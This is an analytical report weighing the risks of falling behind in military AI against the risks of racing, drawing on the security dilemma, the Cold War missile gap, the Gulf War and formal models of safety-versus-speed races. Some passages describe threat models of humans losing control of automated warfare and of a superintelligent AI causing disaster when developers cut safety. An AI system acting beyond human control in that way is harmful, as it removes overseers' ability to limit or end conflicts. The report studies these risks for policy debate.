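# Military AI: the cost of falling behind and the cost of racing

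## The two arguments and the assumptions each rests on

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or administration. There are two opposing arguments about how fast a country should develop it. The first is that a government must keep investing in AI research, talent and military use, because a country that falls behind will lose the ability to defend itself. The second is that racing for the lead makes every competitor test less, automate sooner and accept more danger.

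The plainest official statement of the choice comes from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told its senior leaders in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which he signed on 9 January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. The Navy later adopted the same ranking in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

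Hegseth acknowledges that moving quickly will put flawed systems in the field, but judges that moving slowly would be worse. He does not quantify either risk, so his judgement depends on his assumptions about them.

### The case for investing

Written out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. AI gives a real military advantage.
2. The advantage depends on steady spending on research, people, computing power and adoption (putting a technology into wide, routine use, as opposed to inventing or buying it).
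3. Lost ground is slow or impossible to recover.
4. Rivals will not hold back.

The advantage is clearest in command. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the mechanism in Nuño Sempere's *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025). A force that gathers more information than its enemy, understands it sooner and acts on it in a coordinated way can change the battlefield faster than the enemy can react, so the enemy is always responding to the situation as it was, say, six hours earlier.

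A slower and perhaps larger advantage comes through the economy. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compared AI with industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. These figures are good support for the idea that countries that fall behind stay behind. But they cover whole economies over a century, so they are little help in estimating how much military advantage a country would lose by buying targeting software a year late.

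People who make the case in public often go further, as in a 2026 opinion piece in The Daily Signal: "Those who hesitate will be left behind permanently." The military record is less absolute. Scharre (2026), in the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*, cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. Most wars, then, are fought between sides with similar technology, and methods matter more than equipment. Scharre also gives the example of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon took years to invest seriously in armoured vehicles, then fielded 10,000 of them in about eighteen months once the defense secretary made them a priority in 2007. It recovered quickly, but the troops who had driven without them in the meantime suffered for the delay.

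Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance, and that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into warfare. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) adds that China knows it is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

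### The case against racing

1. Safety work (testing, evaluation, safeguards and the research that makes a system reliable and controllable) costs time.
2. Competition makes each side do less of it.
3. Failures hurt the side that fields the system, and may hurt everyone.
4. Restraint or agreement is possible.

Militaries use a formal process called test and evaluation to check that a system works and is safe, both before and after they field it. Scharre's 2021 article describes what happened when the developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, cut this process short. Under what government auditors called "schedule pressures", they ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition called a vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. AI adds to the testing burden because machine learning fails in new ways and needs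 new kinds of test. RAND researchers judged in 2019 that the Pentagon's procedures were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

The Osprey's programme manager, however, blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that safety work takes time and that managers under pressure will skip it. The argument depends most on the claim that competition between countries has the same effect, but the case does not show this, and the claim has the least direct evidence here.

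Harm to the side that fields the weapon is better documented. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, in part because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) reports that after the second shootdown, commanders could not trust Patriot and effectively took it out of action for the rest of the Iraq invasion. Scharre's example of harm to everyone is NotPetya, a Russian cyber weapon that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and did $10 billion of damage.

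These premises are in slight tension. If a failure falls mainly on the side that fields the system, that side has good reason to test whether or not it has rivals. Racing makes things worse only if some of the harm falls on others or if officials misjudge the risk to their own side. Scharre thinks they do misjudge it, because nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology and institutions that badly want a capability can distort their own view of the danger.

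The most contested point is whether anyone can agree to slow down. Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026, counts more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The United States is among a few powers that oppose even discussing one. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) from CISS, a Tsinghua University centre. A dialogue is still far from a limit, and a few weeks later the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

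The two lists of assumptions conflict less than their supporters suggest. Someone can believe that AI wins battles, that it takes steady funding and that catching up is slow, and also believe that haste produces dangerous weapons. Scharre believes roughly that, and wants the United States to adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. The two sides disagree directly about rivals. One expects them to press on whatever happens, and the other thinks they might stop. Both tend to treat a rival's conduct as a fact to discover, though it may partly be a response to what their own country does.

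### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how that happens. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make other states less safe. Its neighbours cannot be sure what it intends, let alone what its next government will intend, so they arm as well. The first state then feels threatened by their arms. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the result as a spiral in which states that want only security end up competing.

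Jervis found the reasoning in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memo therefore favoured building, but it left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build. Hegseth's comparison of fast and slow is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out China's response.

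Jervis analysed such choices as games in which each side either cooperates (holds back) or defects (arms). In the Stag Hunt, every state most wants joint restraint and arms only because it fears the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to arm while the other holds back, so arming is the only rational move in a single round, though cooperation becomes possible over many rounds. In both games the worst result is to hold back alone, and Jervis thought that fear of this result drives the dilemma more than anything else. How much harm a lag would do therefore matters to both arguments. A state that can survive being cheated for a while can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Americans disagreed about this when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought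 such a lead would be catastrophic.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival responds with one smaller still, and the arms race dies down. When attack has the advantage, arms races are likely and both sides have a reason to strike first in a crisis. If states can tell the weapons apart, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Jervis called the combination of an advantage for attack and indistinguishable weapons "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it.

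So a build-up deters a rival that wants to expand and would treat weakness as an opening, but it provokes one that is mainly afraid. A frightened rival and an ambitious one may buy the same weapons, and mistaking either for the other can be ruinous. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis, who wanted statesmen to understand the dilemma, concluded that their policy "helped destroy Europe".

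Offensive and defensive uses of military AI are hard to tell apart, because software that plans the defence of an island can also plan its invasion. The evidence on whether attack or defence is cheaper is mixed. Scharre's 2026 essay puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $35,000 or less and that of the Patriot missile that intercepts it at $4 million, more than 100 times as much. A newer interceptor costs about $15,000, which would make defence cheaper than attack if a Shahed costs $35,000. In Ukraine, constant drone surveillance makes it hard for either army to mass its forces, which probably hampers the attacker more.

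### Scharre's case that there was no arms race

In everyday use, an arms race means two or more rivals building up weapons quickly in response to each other. In 2021 Scharre applied a stricter test, borrowed from the political scientist Michael Wallace. States normally raise military spending by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race the increase exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, so even doubling it within a year would have added less than 1% to defence spending. Scharre also argued that AI is more a general-purpose technology like electricity than a weapon. Scharre still held this view in December 2025, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview in which Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the budget and called the rivalry a competition over adoption.

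The spending test has held up less well than the rest. Scharre anticipated the objection that private companies pay for most AI, and answered that most of what they build is not weaponry. That was a fair answer in 2021, but by 2026 the US military was using commercial language models to plan strikes on Iran, so its own AI budget is an increasingly poor measure of the military capability it can draw on.

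Although Scharre saw no arms race, his 2021 article describes three dangers that can arise from ordinary rivalry. The first is loss of human control. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre thought humans and machines made the best decisions together, but feared that states would leave decisions to machines alone to keep pace.

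If everyone does this, the danger is that war will speed up. Once fighting moves faster than people can make decisions, leaders may be unable to limit or end a war. Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators there use circuit breakers to halt trading, but no regulator has that kind of authority over states. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that war might take several decades to reach such speeds.

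Hurried testing could come much sooner, and it requires only the belief that a race is under way. Scharre therefore advised governments not to proclaim an "AI arms race", a phrase that Hegseth's strategy uses.

### Three kinds of lead

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Much of the debate conflates these three questions, which need separate answers.

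Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Scharre's 2026 essay puts Chinese frontier models only a few months behind American ones and calls this "essentially technological parity". Chinese companies close much of the gap by training on the output of American models, which makes it comparatively quick to catch up and hard to keep a lead.

A lead in military use depends on how widely and how well armed forces employ AI. Much military AI consists of decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets or plans for a human to approve. Having the best model may matter little here. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it gave naval aviation to the air force. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon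 has historically under-deployed AI, according to its research chief, Emil Michael.

A country leads in weapons by having more fielded systems and more factories to build them. By Scharre's figures, Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is buying 50,000, and a language model alone would not close that gap.

The United States can therefore be slightly ahead in models and far behind in cheap drones at the same time. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* complained that American policy assumes a lead in models automatically becomes a military advantage. The case for investing is weakest where it relies on this assumption and uses a shortage of drones to justify spending on frontier models. Opponents of racing can also confuse the commercial race with the military one. A company that rushes out a chatbot and an army that skips a weapons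 test are under different pressures and need different remedies.

### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real military advantage | A force with AI does measurably better than a similar force without it | The gain disappears once the enemy adapts, or numbers and training explain it |
| The advantage depends on steady spending | Capability grows with funding and stalls when funding stops | Money goes in and little reaches the field, or a poorer rival keeps up by copying |
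| Lost ground is slow or impossible to recover | A laggard tries hard and stays behind for years | A laggard catches up soon after it makes the effort |
| Rivals will not hold back | A rival speeds up while the other side pauses | A rival matches a pause, or builds mainly in reply to the other side |
| Safety work costs time | Careful testing delays fielding | Early testing saves more time in repairs than it takes |
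| Competition reduces safety work | Officials cut tests and give a rival's progress as the reason | Standards hold under pressure, or fall just as far where no rival exists |
| Failures hurt the fielding side and perhaps everyone | Accidents kill friendly troops or civilians, force withdrawals or widen a war | Hurried systems work well enough, and their faults cost less than delay |
| Restraint or agreement is possible | Rivals accept limits, check them and keep them | Talks yield no limits, or one side cheats undetected |

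The harm from falling behind is the hardest of these to measure. A country that armed and was never attacked cannot prove that its arms were the reason, and estimates of a rival's strength come from people who often have an interest in protecting their budgets. Past rivalries provide better evidence than current ones because archives eventually show how strong the other side really was.

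## Cold War precedents: the missile gap and precision weapons

Between 1957 and 1961 many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. Declassified CIA papers show how wrong they were. People who think fears of a rival are overblown often cite this episode, while those who favour investment can point to the guided bombs, stealth aircraft and sensors that the United States developed from the 1970s and used against Iraq in 1991.

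### The missile gap

The alarm began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced an ICBM test, and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. On 7 November President Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed the Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman. The council had asked mainly about protecting civilians, but the panel answered that the country's safety rested on its nuclear bombers. It warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might destroy almost all of them on the ground, and that the next two years seemed critical. It wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year, and it proposed another $25 billion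 for air defences and fallout shelters.

Eisenhower did not accept the whole programme. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report, in January 1958 he approved a decision calling for further studies of air defence, shelters and the retaliatory force. By then the intelligence agencies had produced their most alarming forecast, that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

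The agencies later lowered that figure, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history released in 2011, compared the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established.

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by the intelligence agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
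| Forecast by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Better evidence came from U-2 aircraft, a satellite and a spy. The American U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when, on 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down one sent to inspect suspected missile sites and captured its pilot. That August a satellite returned its first usable film. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes figures that give the United States about forty ICBMs at the time, ten for every Soviet one.

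### Why the estimates were wrong and who gained

American analysts' biggest mistake was to expect the Soviet Union to field large numbers of its first ICBM, the SS-6. The missile flew well, but it was enormous, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) concludes that some time in 1958 Soviet leaders chose to field only a few and wait for a better missile. The continuing SS-6 tests misled the analysts, and so did Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun. CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

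Some evidence suggested that the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had run 25 tests, when it had expected 30 to 40. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, worked out that a force of about 500 missiles would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody could find them. By April 1960 an interagency group had gone through about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. But U-2 flights had missed large areas, so analysts reasoned that failing to find missiles did not show there were none. That was sensible on any single day, but over three years it made the forecast very hard to disprove. The estimators also preferred to lower their figures gradually, so each estimate kept much of the error in the one before.

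Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, admitted in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was too fragmentary to support numbers. The board gave them anyway because the weapon was so important to American planning. Kent would have refused to give any for a less important one.

Several people gained from high estimates of Soviet missile strength. Air Force generals used the Soviet threat to attack Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from Senators Symington, Jackson, Johnson and Kennedy. Kennedy became president after promising to close the gap. He may have believed in it, since definitive proof that it did not exist came only in late 1961, as *Of myths and missiles* points out. Khrushchev gained the appearance of a missile force without paying for one. The Army and Navy made the lowest forecasts and came closest to the truth. A small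 Soviet force presumably suited them as well, because they competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter note that the August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

The correction did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. Khrushchev had sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, and most historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. After the Cuban missile crisis the Soviets built quickly, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

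American fear of a missile gap probably helped set off a spiral, but some Soviet build-up was coming anyway. The Soviets were already testing their second-generation missile in October 1960, before Kennedy took office, and Penkovsky, while calling the gap a hoax, warned that they would eventually have many missiles. We can only guess how much American policy added to the build-up.

The rivalry also produced one of the worst accidents in the history of rocketry. On 24 October 1960 the new Soviet missile exploded on its pad at the Tyuratam test range. The blast killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and CIA sources reported hundreds dead or injured. Moscow announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and testing at the range stopped for three months. According to Soviet accounts published decades later, the accident happened because Nedelin was rushing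 to launch before the anniversary of the revolution and kept crews working around the fully fuelled missile. This is closer than the Osprey crash to what opponents of racing predict, because the programme existed to match a foreign rival, though the deadline was domestic.

### The missile gap in arguments about AI

Later writers cite the episode to dispute new claims of a gap. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Don’t Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) uses it to argue against people who want a larger American nuclear arsenal, one of whom had quoted Kennedy's line that America should be "second to none". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article applies it to AI and adds that errors are likely to be worse because software is harder to verify than missiles. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has argued that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend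 heavily trying to copy something that does not work.

Kennedy's officials could settle their argument by counting launchers in photographs. Military AI may never have an equivalent of the September 1961 correction, because a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not whether an army's officers trust the software that runs there or know how to use it.

Sceptics of such gaps can misjudge a rival too. In 2022 the article dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent, but by 2026 Scharre put Chinese frontier models only a few months behind.

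The usual reply to such warnings is that underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating one, because it can endanger the country rather than just waste money. The Gaither panel reasoned this way when it recalled how Germany had eroded British and French military superiority between 1936 and 1939. Even the Bulletin article concedes that the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb in 1942, fearing a German one, "were surely right" given what they knew. Germany had in fact decided against a crash programme that June.

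The reply is that arming is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the rival is as strong as feared, *L* is the loss from being unprepared if so, and *C* is the cost of arming. The Gaither panel's urgent measures came to about $3.8 billion a year, a tenth of the defence budget, and *L* was the loss from a successful nuclear attack, so even a small *p* would have justified them.

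But this calculation omits the security dilemma. If the rival was not ahead, arming may push it to build weapons it would not otherwise have built. Call that harm *R*. Arming is then worthwhile only when *pL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*. People who argue that overestimating is cheap usually count *C* and leave out *R*. In the 1960s *R* could have been large, because it could have included part of a Soviet force able to destroy the United States.

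Some of the panel's proposals were useful regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had. It recommended keeping bombers ready to take off within minutes, spreading them over more airfields, building radars to detect a missile attack, and collecting much better intelligence. These measures made a surprise attack less likely to succeed and, with the partial exception of the bomber alert, gave Moscow little new to fear. The proposed increase from 80 to 600 ICBMs made sense mainly if the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were right. Better intelligence was the most valuable of the proposals because it ended the fear of a missile gap.

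### Precision weapons and the 1991 Gulf War

William Perry, then at an electronics laboratory, was one of the outside experts who reviewed the missile estimates in 1959 and again in 1961. From 1977 to 1981 he ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, where he backed stealth, better sensors and guided weapons to counter the Soviet bloc's much larger number of tanks. American pilots had already dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. A stealth test aircraft flew in 1977, and the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft, entered service in 1983.

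The test came against Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The air campaign began five months later and lasted 43 days, with a ground offensive in the last 100 hours. According to Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the American-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high. Every published forecast had overestimated casualties, the most accurate by a factor of three.

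This is strong evidence that military technology can take years of steady funding and that a country that has fallen behind cannot always buy it quickly. Nobody could have invented stealth aircraft and trained their pilots in the five months before the fighting. But American engineers and pilots had well over a decade to build, test and learn to use the equipment, so the case supports patient investment much better than it supports cutting tests to go faster.

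The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, spent more than three years matching records of air strikes with records of damage. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), found that guided weapons made up 8% of the tonnage dropped and 84% of the cost. Destroyed targets had received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Cloud, smoke and even high humidity degraded the sensors, and pilots sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck. The F-117's manufacturer advertised "80 per cent direct hits". The Independent printed that claim beside GAO's estimate of a 41 to 60% chance of a hit on a scheduled mission.

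The Pentagon replied that the advanced weapons could not be compared with older ones because commanders had sent them against the toughest defences, The Spokesman-Review reported. That is a fair objection to the comparisons, but it does not support the 80% figure. The auditors called the air campaign highly successful, but said that the Pentagon and its suppliers had overstated how well particular systems worked and that the Pentagon was making large purchases based on those claims.

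### Biddle's objection

Stephen Biddle agreed that technology mattered in 1991 but denied that it alone won the war with so few losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought. The US Marines attacked with tanks from the 1960s that had no thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern tanks almost always lost to a well-drilled mock enemy with simulated Soviet ones.

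Biddle first points to Iraqi mistakes. Republican Guard crews parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which gave no protection and made their positions visible from thousands of metres away. Their forward observers failed to warn them that American ground forces were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews took the first explosions for another air raid and ran from their vehicles to shelters. At the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

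The American force in that battle had 68 armoured vehicles. Analysts had recorded the fighting in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, and Biddle used simulations in which they changed the technology, the Iraqi mistakes or the American performance.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
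| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a badly spread-out attack | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

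Losses rise from 2 to 40 without the technology, and to almost 50 with the technology but with the Iraqi mistakes corrected. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference in a war between two skilled ones. He warned against cutting training to pay for modernisation.

The simulations support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. None of the eight runs tests a force without the technology against an enemy that avoids the mistakes, so they cannot show how much the technology helps against a good army. They also cover only one battle, fought in a desert.

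Other analysts disputed the whole account, and Biddle (1997) replied at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press thought that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough. Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts to the coalition's better information about the battlefield. Biddle answered that he and Press were explaining different things. Skill alone, he argued, might have produced a one-sided victory like Israel's in 1967, but not losses ten times lower than Israel's. If he is right, a country that lagged in technology but trained well could still have beaten Iraq, though with heavier losses.

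### Who gains from a new technology

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding have tried to explain more generally why some countries benefit from a new technology and others do not.

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both money and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Rich established powers tend to adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits, and so keep their position. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, they may do worse than newcomers with less to unlearn. Horowitz's dissertation of the same title lists countering the innovation, finding allies and moving towards neutrality as options for states that cannot adopt it.

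The theory's weak point is that organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. When Horowitz studied terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, an academic forum, argued that size was a better measure. Without an agreed measure, analysts can easily blame rigidity after an armed force has failed but will struggle to identify it beforehand.

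Ding's theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about whole economies. It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses in almost every industry but took decades to produce their full benefits. Ding argues that the country that spread them most widely gained more than the country that invented them or led in a few glamorous industries. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan never did, which Ding attributes to American firms using computers across more of the economy.

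In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that his book examines how technology, where it was the driving force, raised British productivity. He said it does not try to explain fully why Britain became a great power. Turning higher productivity into military strength is a further step, which can take a long time.

Several writers now apply similar reasoning to AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that putting AI to work at scale matters more than having the best model, and that China may already be years ahead at this. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* quotes a similar view about armed forces, that a three-month lead in frontier models can vanish if the other side builds them into its operations faster.

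Neither theory gives a timetable, but both help explain how much a lag would hurt. On Horowitz's account, a one-year lag in buying equipment is usually tolerable unless a war starts during that year, because a rich country can spend more to catch up and can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. A ten-year lag in adoption is much more serious. By then the rival has trained a generation of officers in the new methods and promoted the ones who were good at them, and a country can't quickly buy that experience.

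Ding argues that being a year late with an invention hardly matters if its benefits take decades to arrive, but that being ten years late in spreading it does, because the loss compounds. Suppose that wide use of AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth. A country that goes without it for one year is 1% behind, and after ten years the gap is over 10%. The lost output would pay for a lot of weapons, but losing it would not by itself cause defeat in a war. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, all these periods would be shorter.

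Both theories weaken the argument that a country must be first in military AI, but they strengthen the argument that it must keep working on it. Under either theory, a country can spend a few months on safety testing with little disadvantage, unless war is close. If an accident makes officers distrust a system, as happened with Patriot in 2003, adoption may slow by more than the testing would have delayed it.

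### Do arms races make war likelier?

Statistical studies offer qualified support for the idea that arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace, whose spending test Scharre borrowed, published the best-known result in 1979. He checked whether both sides had been arming rapidly before each of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

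Critics quickly attacked those figures. Wallace had counted each world war as many separate disputes between pairs of states, which multiplied the cases of an arms race preceding a war. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 using different rules. He found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars had followed no such build-up. In the late 1990s, Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement and found that build-ups did make disputes between major powers more likely to escalate before the Second World War. She found little sign of this afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful.

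None of this shows that the arms caused the wars. States build up fastest against the rivals they most expect to fight, so the same hostility can produce both the build-up and the war. The definition of a race also matters. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* explains that Wallace included only build-ups that came from the rivalry itself, between countries of "roughly comparable" strength. A contributor to War on the Rocks objects to calling today's American nuclear programmes a race when the Air Force will spend over a decade just developing a new cruise missile. Studies that measure arms races by military spending would miss the private money behind much of today's AI.

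## Mathematical models of racing and safety

In historical records, the effects of an arms race are hard to separate from those of the hostility behind it. A mathematical model can separate them because the modeler chooses what changes and what stays the same. It can show which beliefs about rivals, leads and accidents support which conclusions, but it cannot show that governments behave as it assumes.

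Most of these models concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, and assume that its failure would harm everyone. The results apply only partly to targeting software or drones because the stakes are lower.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later researchers have extended or disputed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

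A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ and has chosen safety *s*.

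1. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability just below *s* − Δ, so gambling is worth about *s* − Δ to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard gets 1 − *e* when it does. Waiting is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Gambling is better when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

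The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the intermediate steps, and apply it to any number of teams by taking Δ as the gap between the top two. Lower safety levels can also be stable, but two teams that begin with full safety and cut it a little at a time will stop at this level.

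| Lead in capability (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 or more | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

The third row is easy to check. With the leader's safety at 0.5, the laggard gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by waiting and slightly less than 0.3 by gambling, so it waits. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard would get 0.36 by waiting but almost 0.4 by gambling, so it would overtake.

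The lead is measured in units of safety, not months, so a lead of 0.2 means that the laggard must set its safety 0.2 lower than the leader's to catch up. Nobody has measured a real lead in these units, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

People on both sides of the argument about investment can use this result. A country that invests and widens its lead can take more precautions, and the risk falls. The risk rises when a rival invests and catches up. If both spend equally, Δ stays the same and the spending does not improve safety. The formula also gives the same risk for a Chinese lead of 0.5 as for an American one, provided enmity is the same on both sides.

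Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, either change lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. So a policy can widen the lead without reducing the risk if it also makes the rival more hostile. For example, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 leaves the leader's safety at 0.4.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

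In that model a tie is the worst case, because the leader has no room for any precautions. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft about competition between states, found that a tie can be the safer position. It defines AI weapons as any use of AI by a state to increase its relative power, so its model is closer than most of the others to this report's definition of military AI.

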